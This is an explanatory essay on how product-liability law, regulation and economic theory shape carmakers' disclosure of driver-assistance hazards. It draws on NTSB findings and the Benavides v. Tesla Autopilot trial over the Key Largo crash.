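# Driver-assistance liability cases and what they show about incentives to disclose AI safety information

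## Driver assistance, product liability and safety disclosure: the basics

Driver-assistance liability cases are lawsuits, recalls and regulatory actions over cars that steer and control their own speed while a human driver must watch the road. Tesla, with its Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems, accounts for most of the American record, though Ford, General Motors and Mercedes-Benz sell systems of their own. A decade of these cases bears on whether companies that sell AI products disclose more or less about the dangers when injured people can sue them. The evidence includes what carmakers told drivers, regulators and courts, including how they described the driver's share of the responsibility, and how serious they were about building cars that check whether the driver is paying attention.

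### A motorway trip at Level 2

A driver on a motorway at 70 mph switches on two functions. Adaptive cruise control holds the chosen speed and slows the car to keep a gap behind the vehicle ahead. Lane centring uses a forward camera to read the road markings and makes constant small corrections to the steering. Either function alone is Level 1 on the scale most people in the field use, which the engineering association SAE International sets out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Together they make a Level 2 driver-assistance system. The driver may then have almost nothing to do for an hour. But a Level 2 system can recognise and respond to only some of the things that happen on a road, and the driver must notice and deal with the rest.

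On 24 February 2024 that division of labour failed on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph with BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, in operation. A Chevrolet ahead of it moved sharply to the right, leaving a stationary Honda in the Ford's lane. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver had been looking at the infotainment screen, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator. A stopped car, at night, at motorway speed, was probably also more than the Ford's collision-avoidance system could handle. (The Honda's driver was drunk, which may have contributed.)

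*Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson, 2024), a law professor's survey of driver-assistance disputes, cites research that people need at least two to three seconds to register that a warning calls for action. A car travelling at 33 metres a second (about 120 km/h) covers 67 to 100 metres in that time. Drivers using Level 1 or Level 2 systems also brake up to 1.5 seconds later than drivers in manual control, which adds up to another 50 metres.

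Inattention of this kind is predictable. Around 2013 Google let ordinary employees commute in cars with a prototype motorway system and put cameras in the cabins. One man worked on his laptop, and another slept for 27 minutes at 60 mph. Nobody crashed, but Google dropped the product and turned to cars that need no human driver, the project that became Waymo. Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying problem in industrial plants in 1983. She wrote that automation removes the easy parts of the operator's task and can make the difficult parts harder. Researchers also point to lost feedback. A driver who looks down in an ordinary car drifts, gets a fright and looks up sooner the next time. Lane centring keeps the car in place, so the driver doesn't get that warning. In September 2026 a Democratic lawmaker was still pressing the federal safety agency to act on misuse of Autopilot and Full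 Self-Driving, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

### Levels, limits and monitoring

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road throughout and steps in |
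| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | May look away, but must take over on an alert |
| 4 | Does all the driving under set conditions and can reach a safe stop unaided | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | Drives wherever a competent human could | Rides as a passenger |

A system's level under SAE International's scheme reflects what its maker intends, rather than how capable it is. The maker chooses the level and defines the system's proper use, and a driver who ignores the road is still the driver. William Widen and Philip Koopman, two critics whom Robertson quotes, suspect that this suits the industry. They infer that makers like the unofficial label "Level 2 plus" because it advertises advanced technology without attracting the oversight that goes with Level 3, and leaves the driver responsible for crashes. They propose classifying any car whose computer steers through junctions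 as highly automated, whatever the maker calls it. By contrast, some makers of Level 3 systems have accepted liability while the system drives.

Every system below Level 5 has an operational design domain, the roads, speeds and conditions for which the maker designed it. When Mercedes-Benz announced the first Level 3 system for American buyers in 2023, its domain was limited to Nevada freeways, at up to 40 mph, in daylight and decent weather. Level 3 and 4 systems by definition enforce such limits themselves. A Level 2 system doesn't have to, so a driver may be able to switch it on where it wasn't designed to work. Makers can choose to prevent this with geofencing, software that keeps a system off outside chosen places or road types.

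Driver monitoring, the other optional safeguard, uses sensors and rules to check whether the driver is attentive, and warns the driver or locks the system if not. Tesla relied for years on steering-wheel sensors, which register pressure on the wheel. One company sold a small weight called "Autopilot Buddy" to imitate a hand until regulators told it to stop in 2018. Cameras do better, though Ford's had flaws. The NTSB found that in San Antonio, brief glances at the road were enough to reset the distraction timer. The camera system also could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one watching a phone held up in front of it. The NTSB (2026) also noted that drivers could set the car's cruise control as much as 20 mph above the speed limit.

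### How American law reaches the maker

Carmakers generally maintain that because drivers must supervise Level 2 systems, the driver alone is liable for a crash. Robertson thinks this is probably wrong under existing law, which gives injured people several claims against the maker. Nearly all are state-law claims, and the details vary by state.

The central claim is design defect, a flaw in the design of a whole product line that makes it unreasonably dangerous. A manufacturing defect is usually a fault in a single item, which rarely describes software because every car runs the same code. Courts use two tests for design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, which most states follow, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk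 at acceptable cost. California requires the maker to justify its design once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, while South Carolina requires the plaintiff to present a reasonable alternative design.

Which disclosures matter depends on whether a court uses the consumer-expectations test or the risk-utility test. What buyers expect depends partly on what the maker told them, so advertising is natural evidence under the first test. Under the second, lawyers search the engineering files to learn which cameras or lockouts the company considered and what they would have cost. In practice the difference may be small, since courts often interpret expectations in cost-benefit terms.

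A hypothetical from the columnist Brad Templeton shows how hard it can be to weigh a system's risks against its benefits. Suppose 90% of drivers supervise a system well and are 50% safer with it, while 10% supervise badly and become twice as dangerous. Overall, crashes fall to 65% of the ordinary rate. Robertson expects that a court would be unlikely to find a design defect in a system significantly safer overall than conventional cars. That seems too quick, because the risk-utility test compares the product with a better version of itself. If a lockout merely sent the careless 10% back to driving by hand, crashes would fall further, to 55% of the ordinary rate.

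Failure to warn is liability for not telling users adequately about a product's dangers. Makers respond by giving many warnings. In a paper from about 2014, the think tank Brookings quoted the instructions for a Mercedes-Benz cruise control, which told drivers to pay attention to traffic at all times. Such an instruction may not be enough to avoid liability. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many courts follow, a reasonable safer design is preferred to a warning that leaves much of the danger in place because users will foreseeably ignore it. The duty to warn about dangers discovered after the sale is less settled, and it matters for driver assistance because makers keep changing the software in cars they have already sold.

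A buyer can sue for misrepresentation without a crash, arguing that the company sold the car on false claims and asking for the money back. Robertson favours such suits because they make a company pay for exaggeration before anyone gets hurt. Makers can answer that the claims were aspirations, or "puffery", the loose sales talk that courts tend to excuse. States can also regulate advertising directly. Since the start of 2023, California has barred makers and dealers from naming or marketing a partial automation feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car drives itself.

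In most states, how much the maker pays on any of these claims also depends on comparative fault, which divides responsibility, and so damages, among those who caused the harm. If a driver suffers a $10 million loss and a jury puts 60% of the fault on the driver and 40% on the maker, the driver collects $4 million in a state that simply reduces the award, but nothing in a state that bars recovery by anyone more at fault than the defendant. Nebraska is among the states that do not reduce strict product liability awards for the victim's negligence, so the same driver might collect the full amount there.

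Under rules that reduce damages by the driver's share of fault, any fault shifted to the driver saves the maker money. This gives the maker a reason to insist in the manual, and later in court, that the driver is always in charge. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on human-machine interaction, calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for failures they only partly controlled. But the human does not always get more of the blame. In one experiment, sitting judges assigned more fault to an autonomous vehicle than to a human driver, although a fully autonomous car is easier to blame than one with a supervising human inside.

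Punitive damages are awarded on top of compensation, to punish and deter. They generally require something worse than carelessness, such as continuing to sell a product despite a known danger, so a claim for them depends on what the company knew. In 2025, a federal jury in Miami awarded punitive damages against Tesla over a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida.

### What NHTSA and the NTSB can do

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and can require recalls. By NHTSA's count, recalls have covered more than 390 million vehicles since 1966. Carmakers start many recalls themselves.

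Either the government or the manufacturer can start a recall. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes NHTSA, can decide that a vehicle has a safety defect after hearing the maker's case, and then order the company to notify owners and repair the cars. Even without an order, a maker that learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that it concerns safety must notify the government and send owners a clear description of the defect, an evaluation of the risk and an offer of a free remedy. Because this duty depends on the company's own conclusion, a company that takes longer to reach one also discloses later. Makers must also give the regulator copies of what they send to dealers and owners about defects, with an index that the law makes searchable by the public.

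This regime places few requirements on Level 2 (partial automation) systems. The NTSB found that, as of March 2026, the United States had no federal performance requirements for driver monitoring and no rule requiring these systems to record data in a crash.

The NTSB determines the probable cause of accidents and recommends ways to prevent more, according to its *Who We Are and What We Do*. Under the U.S. Code's *49 USC 1131*, it selects which highway crashes to investigate in cooperation with a state. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* explains that the agency cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. It therefore could not require NHTSA, the Transportation Department or Ford to adopt those it sent them after the BlueCruise investigation.

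The NTSB's findings of fact can help either side of an argument. It criticised Ford's driver monitoring. But when a Tesla crashed into a Texas family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman, it found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

### Disclosure to users, to regulators, and to courts and the public

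Carmakers disclose information to users through manuals, dashboard messages and product names. Names convey much of this information, and they have long been a problem. Brookings found a 1958 Chrysler brochure that sold an early form of cruise control as "Auto-Pilot". Makers have wide freedom in what they tell users, and mostly learn whether they went too far when somebody sues.

Disclosure to regulators means defect notices and crash reports, including those that NHTSA has required since 2021 under its Standing General Order. A maker may fail to disclose something simply because it does not know about it. The NTSB found, for example, that Ford's cars did not notify the company of direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment.

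Companies disclose safety information to courts and the public through discovery (the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence), sworn testimony, and data they choose to publish. Much of the most candid material comes out this way, usually years late and under compulsion.

Tesla has made stronger claims about its systems to the public than to regulators. In a 2016 promotional video, the company told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". According to Robertson, a Tesla engineer testified in a deposition that the company had staged the video to show abilities the system did not have. In 2020 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said Tesla was very close to Level 5. Six months later, a Tesla lawyer wrote to California regulators that Autopilot and Full Self-Driving were both Level 2.

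Information given to a regulator does not always reach the public. Popa (2026) reported in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that both US crashes involved Teslas stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, and that Tesla had blacked out the reasons in its reports.

Each kind of evidence on the effect of liability covers only part of the question. Economic theory can show the direction of an incentive, but not how strongly it affects a real company. Trials can make a company's internal documents public, but few disputes reach trial, and a settlement usually ends that access. Advertising cases test a maker's claims against a legal standard without necessarily measuring what drivers believed. Recall files record changes to driver monitoring, but when a maker faces lawsuits and a NHTSA investigation at the same time, the records seldom show which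 one prompted the change. Crash reports depend on what makers happened to learn, and crash counts mean little without the miles driven. Experiments can isolate the effect of a name or a warning on volunteers, who differ from owners who have commuted with a system for more than a year without incident. Comparing countries comes closest to varying liability itself, but countries with different liability rules also have different regulators, insurance and roads.

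## What economic theory predicts about liability and disclosure

Economists argue for making carmakers liable because people take too little care when somebody else pays for their mistakes. A carmaker that pays nothing for crashes will fit a better driver-monitoring camera only if buyers will pay for it, but one that pays for the harm will fit the camera whenever it costs less than the crashes it prevents. The effect on disclosure is less clear. Telling drivers about a hazard may prevent crashes, but it can also put off buyers and give plaintiffs evidence, so liability could lead a company either to disclose a hazard or to stay silent about it.

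### Care by the maker and care by the driver

The standard model of accidents has two parties who can each spend money or effort on avoiding a crash. Talley (2019), in *Automatorts*, a draft paper on accident law and autonomous vehicles, sets it out for an injurer and a victim. With the maker as injurer and the driver as victim, the total cost to society is:

p(m, d) × H + cost of the maker's care + cost of the driver's care

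Here H is the harm a crash does, and p is the probability of a crash, which falls as the maker's care (m) or the driver's care (d) rises. Total cost is lowest when each party adds care until the last dollar spent saves exactly one dollar of expected harm. If care becomes more expensive for one party, the ideal amount from that party falls. Watching the road for an hour while the car steers itself is costly in this sense because it is tedious and people are bad at it. A camera that detects a driver looking at a phone may cost less.

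Suppose the law leaves every loss with the driver. The maker then gains nothing from care and, in the model, takes none. The driver takes more care to make up for it, but the result is still worse than if both had done their part. If the maker pays for everything, whatever the driver does, the driver has perfect insurance and stops being careful. (That half of the model is the less realistic, since no cheque compensates a dead driver.)

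Fault-based rules do better because they give both the maker and the driver reason to be careful. A maker pays nothing if it meets the required standard of care and pays for the whole loss if it falls just short, so meeting the standard is cheaper. The driver then bears the remaining losses, and so has reason to be careful too. Strict liability, which makes the maker pay whether or not it was careless, works equally well if the maker can avoid liability by showing that the driver was careless. Talley lists Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island and South Carolina as states that refuse this kind of defence in product cases, and expects such rules to make the other party too careless. These predictions assume that courts can observe care and set the standard at the right level, which is hard when the product is new.

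A manual that makes the driver responsible at all times would, if courts treated it as decisive, move the law towards the rule under which the maker takes no care. In practice, makers would still worry about recalls and their reputation. But they could easily skimp on driver monitoring, because it costs them money, annoys some customers and mostly prevents losses that fall on other people. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, expect the legal question to shift from the driver's care to the car's design as cars do more of the driving. Level 2 systems are in the middle of that shift, so the driver and the maker can each plausibly blame the other.

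### Why silence should look bad

Grossman (1981) argues in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that a seller with something to hide can't profit from hiding it. He imagines a seller of boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and the seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the label says "at least six", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

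Economic theory predicts that the carmaker with the best crash record will publish it. The makers that stay silent then look worse on average, so the best of them publishes too, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman's version applies even to a single firm with no competitors that sells a new kind of product to buyers who know little about it, which is roughly how driver assistance began.

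This argument depends on conditions that the market for driver assistance mostly doesn't meet. If it did, there would be little need for disclosure laws beyond a ban on lying.

Buyers have to be able to check the seller's claim. Grossman contrasts a claim about a diamond's weight, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. "Safer than a human driver" is closer to the doctor's claim. To check it, a buyer would need to know how many miles the cars drove, on which roads and with what kind of drivers, and the maker holds most of those figures.

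Full disclosure also depends on buyers noticing what is missing. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who may conceal any of his data about a product but may not misport it. A buyer who can detect concealment assumes the worst about anything the salesman holds back, so the salesman reveals everything. But when the buyer can take in only a few of the facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A car buyer who reads one headline figure on crashes is in that position.

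Finally, buyers have to agree about what is good. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that when customers value a product's features differently, good and bad firms alike may stay quiet about quality even if disclosure is free. Strict driver monitoring may be such a feature, since it reassures some buyers and irritates others. Unraveling fails often enough that Dranove and Jin (2010), in their survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, make why it fails the first of their main theoretical issues.

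Grossman argues that sellers can offer a warranty in place of claims that buyers can't check. Buyers may find it hard to verify how well a car was built, but they can easily see that it has broken down. A good maker can therefore promise to pay for breakdowns, and buyers should distrust one that promises less. A Level 3 maker that accepts liability while its system drives is offering something close to this. A Level 2 maker's refusal to accept liability is not necessarily a sign of a poor system, because a Level 2 crash also depends on the driver, and a full warranty could make the driver careless. In Grossman's model, the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality.

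### Forced disclosure and the decision to test

Unlike Grossman's seller, who knows how many apples are in the box, a carmaker has to find out how often its system misses a stopped car, and it can choose not to. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models this choice. Firms don't know their product's expected harm, h, at first, but they can learn it by paying for tests, which cost some firms more than others. Buyers can't see h or whether a firm has tested.

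Suppose first that there is no liability and that the law makes firms disclose whatever they learn. Buyers then know that a silent firm hasn't tested, and they assume its product has average risk. If disclosure is voluntary instead, the silent firms include some that never tested and some that tested and got bad results. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they judge a silent firm's product less harshly than they would if they knew its results were bad. Firms with bad results therefore stay silent, and the market doesn't unravel into full disclosure.

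A firm's reason to test also differs under the two rules. π(h) is the firm's profit when buyers believe the expected harm is h, and s is the harm buyers assume when a firm is silent.

- If disclosure is compulsory, testing is worth the average of π(h) over all possible results, minus π(average h). Bad results reduce sales, and the firm can't avoid that.
- If disclosure is voluntary, testing is worth π(h) − π(s) when the result is better than s, and nothing when it is worse, because the firm then says nothing.

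When disclosure is voluntary, a firm that tests its product may gain from the result and risks only the price of the test. Not testing also costs the firm more than it would under mandatory disclosure, because buyers are suspicious of untested products. For both reasons, firms test more when they may keep the results private, and a duty to disclose discourages testing.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, compulsory disclosure gives buyers the bad news that firms would otherwise hide, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to test more and so produces more good news. Either can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple conditions that determine which. They also point out that this trade-off would disappear if the government could perfectly regulate testing, but that real testing rules fall well short. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound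 rider, but not for a heavier one. A law that makes carmakers report the crashes they know about has the same weakness if it doesn't specify what their cars must detect. The model predicts the kind of gap that the NTSB found in Ford's crash notifications, although an ordinary engineering oversight would produce the same gap.

The effect of liability in the model depends on the rule. Under negligence, firms take the required care and so never pay damages, which leaves the results unchanged. Under strict liability, buyers know they will be compensated, so they stop caring about the risk and it no longer matters whether disclosure is compulsory. The firm still wants to know h, because its price has to cover the claims.

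In the paper's closing remarks, Polinsky and Shavell discuss the case closest to driver assistance, in which users can reduce the danger by being careful. They argue that a strictly liable firm with a defence against careless users would want to reveal even bad news, because a warning that makes users more careful reduces the accidents the firm has to pay for. If the losses fall on drivers instead, a warning that the system misses stopped cars at night still reduces the maker's sales but saves it much less money. Shifting blame to the driver therefore weakens the maker's reason to warn as well as its reason to take care.

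### Why a company that knows may keep quiet

The most obvious reason for a company to stay silent about a hazard is to avoid losing sales, which applies with or without lawsuits. Litigation adds other reasons. An engineer's memo about a hazard helps the company fix it but is also proof that the company knew. That proof can support punitive damages, although Talley describes limits on them. For example, Texas caps these awards with a formula based on the victim's losses, and the US Supreme Court has treated awards of about ten times the compensation as constitutionally suspect.

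Not knowing about a risk gives a company some protection from liability, but not much if it should have known. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the Supreme Court of California held that liability for failure to warn requires actual or constructive knowledge of the risk. Constructive knowledge means what the company ought to have known, so evidence about the state of scientific knowledge at the time is relevant, and a company that skips an obvious test may still be held liable.

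Under the Texas Rules of Evidence, *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect*, a plaintiff can use a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser as proof of the defect, so a recall letter that protects the owners who read it also helps owners who sue.

A confidential settlement may benefit both sides while leaving other victims and drivers uninformed. The victim gets money sooner and avoids the risk of losing at trial, and the company keeps its documents away from the next plaintiff's lawyer. But companies don't always settle. Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement before the Key Largo trial.

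### Repairs after a crash

American law removes one penalty for improving a product. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning. The drafters gave two reasons in their notes, which are printed with the rule in the U.S. Code (2023). The first is that a repair isn't really an admission of fault, and they quote an English judge who in 1869 rejected the idea that because the world "gets wiser as it gets older" it must have been foolish before. The second, which they found more impressive, is that the law shouldn't discourage people from making things safer.

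The exceptions matter a good deal in car cases. A plaintiff may use the repair for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness, or showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes it. In a 1961 case, the court let a jury hear about a later design change to an aircraft part because it showed that a safer design was possible. A company can often keep such evidence out by conceding that the precaution was feasible.

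The rule covers only measures taken after the injury in the lawsuit. If a maker improves its driver monitoring in June, the rule keeps the change out of a case about a crash in May, but not out of a case about a crash in July, even if the car was built years earlier. A maker that updates its software every few weeks will have made many changes before a given crash, and the rule doesn't cover those. The text protects the measure itself and doesn't mention the internal analysis that led to it.

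States differ on whether juries may hear about safety changes made after an accident. In the Supreme Court of California's *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974), a passenger was seriously injured when a Scout vehicle plunged 500 feet into a canyon. He blamed its aluminium gearbox, which the maker switched to malleable iron three years after the accident. The court let the jury hear about the switch because California's rule against such evidence covered negligence and "culpable conduct", and this was a strict liability claim. The majority thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would refuse to improve a product, and so risk many more lawsuits, merely to keep one piece of evidence from a jury. The dissenting judge replied that carmakers change hundreds of things every year for many reasons, and that a jury might treat any of them as an admission.

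The majority's economic argument seems right for a serious hazard, where future claims would far exceed the cost of the evidence. It is less convincing for a marginal improvement that prevents few crashes. California courts still exclude later repairs as proof of negligence, according to Advocate Magazine's *Admitting subsequent repairs into evidence*. Committee comments published by the Minnesota Legislature cite a 1987 decision that rejected the California approach, and favour excluding evidence of later repairs from failure-to-warn cases as well.

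### An invented example

Suppose a carmaker learns that its Level 2 system sometimes fails to see stopped vehicles at night. The figures here are invented. If the company tells the public, it loses $70 million in sales and pays $30 million in extra claims over past crashes, so disclosure costs it $100 million. If it says nothing, there is a 10% chance that the hazard comes to light anyway, through a lawsuit, an investigation or a former employee. Concealment would then cost it an added $400 million in punitive damages, fines and lost trust. The expected cost of silence is 10% of $400 million, or $40 million, so a company that cares only about money stays silent.

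| What changes | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100m | 10% × $400m = $40m | Silence |
| Detection rises to 30% | $100m | 30% × $400m = $120m | Disclosure |
| Added penalty rises to $1.2bn | $100m | 10% × $1.2bn = $120m | Disclosure |
| Plaintiffs can't use the notice as evidence, so no extra claims | $70m | $40m | Silence |
| The company reports in confidence to a regulator, so no extra claims and only $20m in lost sales | $20m | $40m | Disclosure |

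With the original costs, the company discloses once the chance of exposure passes 25% ($100 million divided by $400 million). Legal caps on punitive damages make a larger penalty harder to impose, so raising the chance of detection may be more practical.

Protection encourages companies to disclose only if it covers enough of the losses they fear. In this example, keeping the notice out of court isn't enough, because most of the cost comes from lost sales. Confidential reporting to the regulator, like the protected reporting used in aviation, does lead the company to disclose. But buyers aren't told, so it helps only if the regulator acts on what it learns.

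How courts divide blame between drivers and the maker can also reverse the result. Suppose a public warning would prevent $200 million of harm from future crashes. If courts blame drivers for all of that harm, the result in the table doesn't change. If they assign 40% of it to the maker, silence costs the company another $80 million, for a total of $120 million, and the company discloses even with no change in detection or penalties.

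Some of these changes can also discourage testing. In the starting case, discovering the hazard costs the company $40 million, because it can keep quiet. With better detection or a larger penalty, its cheapest option after a bad result is to disclose, which costs $100 million. This gives the company more reason not to run the test, unless courts would punish it for failing to look or the test would let it fix the problem cheaply.

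### Four predictions

These models are simpler than any real company, but they imply some things that the evidence on driver assistance can support or contradict.

1. Makers will volunteer favourable safety figures of their own choosing, and hold back the data that would let outsiders check them. A maker that regularly published unflattering figures without an order to do so would count against this.
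2. Bad news will come out mainly where someone can force it out, through discovery, an investigation or a reporting rule, and settlements will slow it down. Makers that warned the public about hazards before any lawsuit or inquiry began would be evidence the other way.
3. Where courts and lawmakers put more of the loss on makers, makers will spend more on driver monitoring and give clearer warnings. If monitoring improves just as much where drivers carry nearly all the blame, something other than liability is probably responsible.
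4. Rules that require makers to report what they know, without requiring them to find out, will give makers a reason to collect less. The prediction fails if makers subject to NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order went on to gather more crash data and test more than they otherwise would have.

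## The Benavides trial against Tesla

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over the 2019 crash in Key Largo. This was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Because the two sides never settled, three weeks of testimony and many supporting documents became public. They show in some detail how well Tesla's warnings, records and marketing held up when injured people sued.

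### The crash on Card Sound Road

Most of the facts below come from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a 98-page ruling that Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida issued in June 2025. The two sides agreed on most of these facts.

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S early in 2019, partly to help with a 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo. On the night of 25 April he was driving with Autopilot on, a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane rural road where vehicles often stop at the roadside. Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 mph away from highways, so McGee pressed the accelerator to reach 62. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator, but the car continued to steer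 itself.

Then McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. Ahead, the road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car's computer detected the stop sign, the line on the road, the road's edge, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. It sounded no alert and never applied the emergency brakes, although the collision warning and automatic braking could both work at up to 90 mph. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut off and displayed a visual message. The Tesla hit the side of the Tahoe and pushed it into the couple standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

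*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post report by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes a video shown to the jury and reconstructed from the car's own data. In it, the computer detects a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116. At 62 mph a car travels 91 feet a second, so it would have covered those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Hard braking from that speed takes roughly 160 feet. Automatic braking at the first detection might just have stopped the car and would certainly have slowed it a lot, but an audible warning at that point would probably have come too late for a driver who was looking down. The plaintiffs, however, said the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before impact.

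McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that an attentive driver would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds, and that nothing had stopped him from braking. He knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that reacting to stop signs was his job. But he testified that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot and expected it to avoid crashes, including by stopping for a parked car. A driver can accept that he is in charge and still expect the car to catch his mistakes, and reminding him that he is responsible does little to correct that expectation.

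When a driver ignores repeated prompts to pay attention, Autopilot switches off for the rest of the trip, which Tesla calls a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. Many were less than ten minutes apart, because he often got around the lockout by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On his last trip he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla logged all of this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, thought Tesla should have disabled the steering function for a week after three strikeouts. McGee averaged nearly two a week, so he would have reached that limit within two weeks.

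### What the judge let the jury decide

Tesla asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim before trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. A judge deciding such a request must interpret the evidence in the way most favourable to the party opposing it. Bloom's rulings therefore settled only what the plaintiffs could argue at trial, not whether Tesla had done wrong.

The company's main defence was that McGee alone caused the crash. Versions of this defence had worked before, but Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that the victims here were, for the first time, people outside the car. Bloom held that under Florida law a crash can have several legal causes if each was a substantial factor, and that a jury could find that Autopilot's design had made McGee complacent. But drivers without Autopilot run that stop sign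 too, and Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other main expert, conceded that no specific study showed Autopilot users reaching for dropped objects more often than other drivers. She also agreed it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone in an ordinary car.

One alleged design defect was the lack of a geofence. Tesla's manual said drivers should use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them turn it on along roads like Card Sound Road. Cadillac's Super Cruise already prevented use outside its operational design domain. The manual helped the plaintiffs because it proved that Tesla knew where the system shouldn't be used. A vaguer manual would have given them less evidence, so Tesla's candour put it at a small legal disadvantage. Tesla could have avoided that disadvantage by making the software enforce the manual's limits.

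Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn, since everyone knows that it is dangerous not to watch the road. Bloom thought the relevant question was whether people obviously know not to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she found that reasonable people could disagree. Her reasons included the product's name and Elon Musk's public claims that the system was safer than human drivers. She also cited a survey that Tesla had commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought the car could drive itself. Tesla's publicity therefore weakened a defence that it might otherwise have won on. McGee said Musk's claims had not affected his decision to buy, but that made no difference because the legal test concerns a reasonable person.

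Two rulings dealt with the warnings. Each time a driver switched on the steering function, an on-screen message told him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Florida courts expect a warning to name the danger, such as serious injury or death. The messages named no consequence, so Bloom treated them as closer to instructions than warnings, and Tesla could not rely on them to end the claim.

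The manual has many passages on what the system can't do, many of which warn of "serious injury or death", and Bloom said they appeared accurate and clear. But McGee had never read it. In Florida that usually defeats the claim, on the reasoning that the wording of a warning can't harm someone who didn't read it, unless the manufacturer is to blame for the failure to read. Cummings testified that the electronic manual, which drivers opened on the car's touchscreen, was hard to access and that Tesla could not be sure drivers received the information. Bloom left the question to the jury.

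Under the usual Florida rule, carmakers are safer from complaints about a manual's contents when fewer people read it. Bloom's ruling weakens this strange incentive. A cautious company would respond by moving the frightening warnings from the manual to the screen. That would cost little, but it may do little for a driver who has seen the same message many times.

The plaintiffs lost their claim for negligent misrepresentation. Under Florida law the person suing must have relied on the false statement, and nothing Tesla said about Autopilot had reached the two people standing by the Tahoe. Their lawyers cited a US Supreme Court decision on mail fraud that allowed someone to sue over a lie told to a third party, but Bloom held that it concerned a different kind of wrong. So a company that oversells its system to drivers isn't liable on this ground to the people those drivers hit. The statements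 still reached the jury as evidence on the surviving claims. (Bloom also threw out a manufacturing-defect claim. The plaintiffs had suggested that the law might come to treat mistakes in AI software this way, but they had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design.)

The last ruling allowed punitive damages. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and in car cases its courts look for a reckless disregard for life "equivalent to manslaughter". Bloom relied heavily on an NTSB recommendation, made after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla didn't reply. Bloom concluded that because the company had the technology to comply, a jury could find that it had put product development and profit ahead of human life. Tesla objected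 that NHTSA had rejected the NTSB's advice, and that a Florida appeals court had barred punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Banner*, a few months earlier. Bloom answered that her case had a fuller record of what Tesla knew and could have done.

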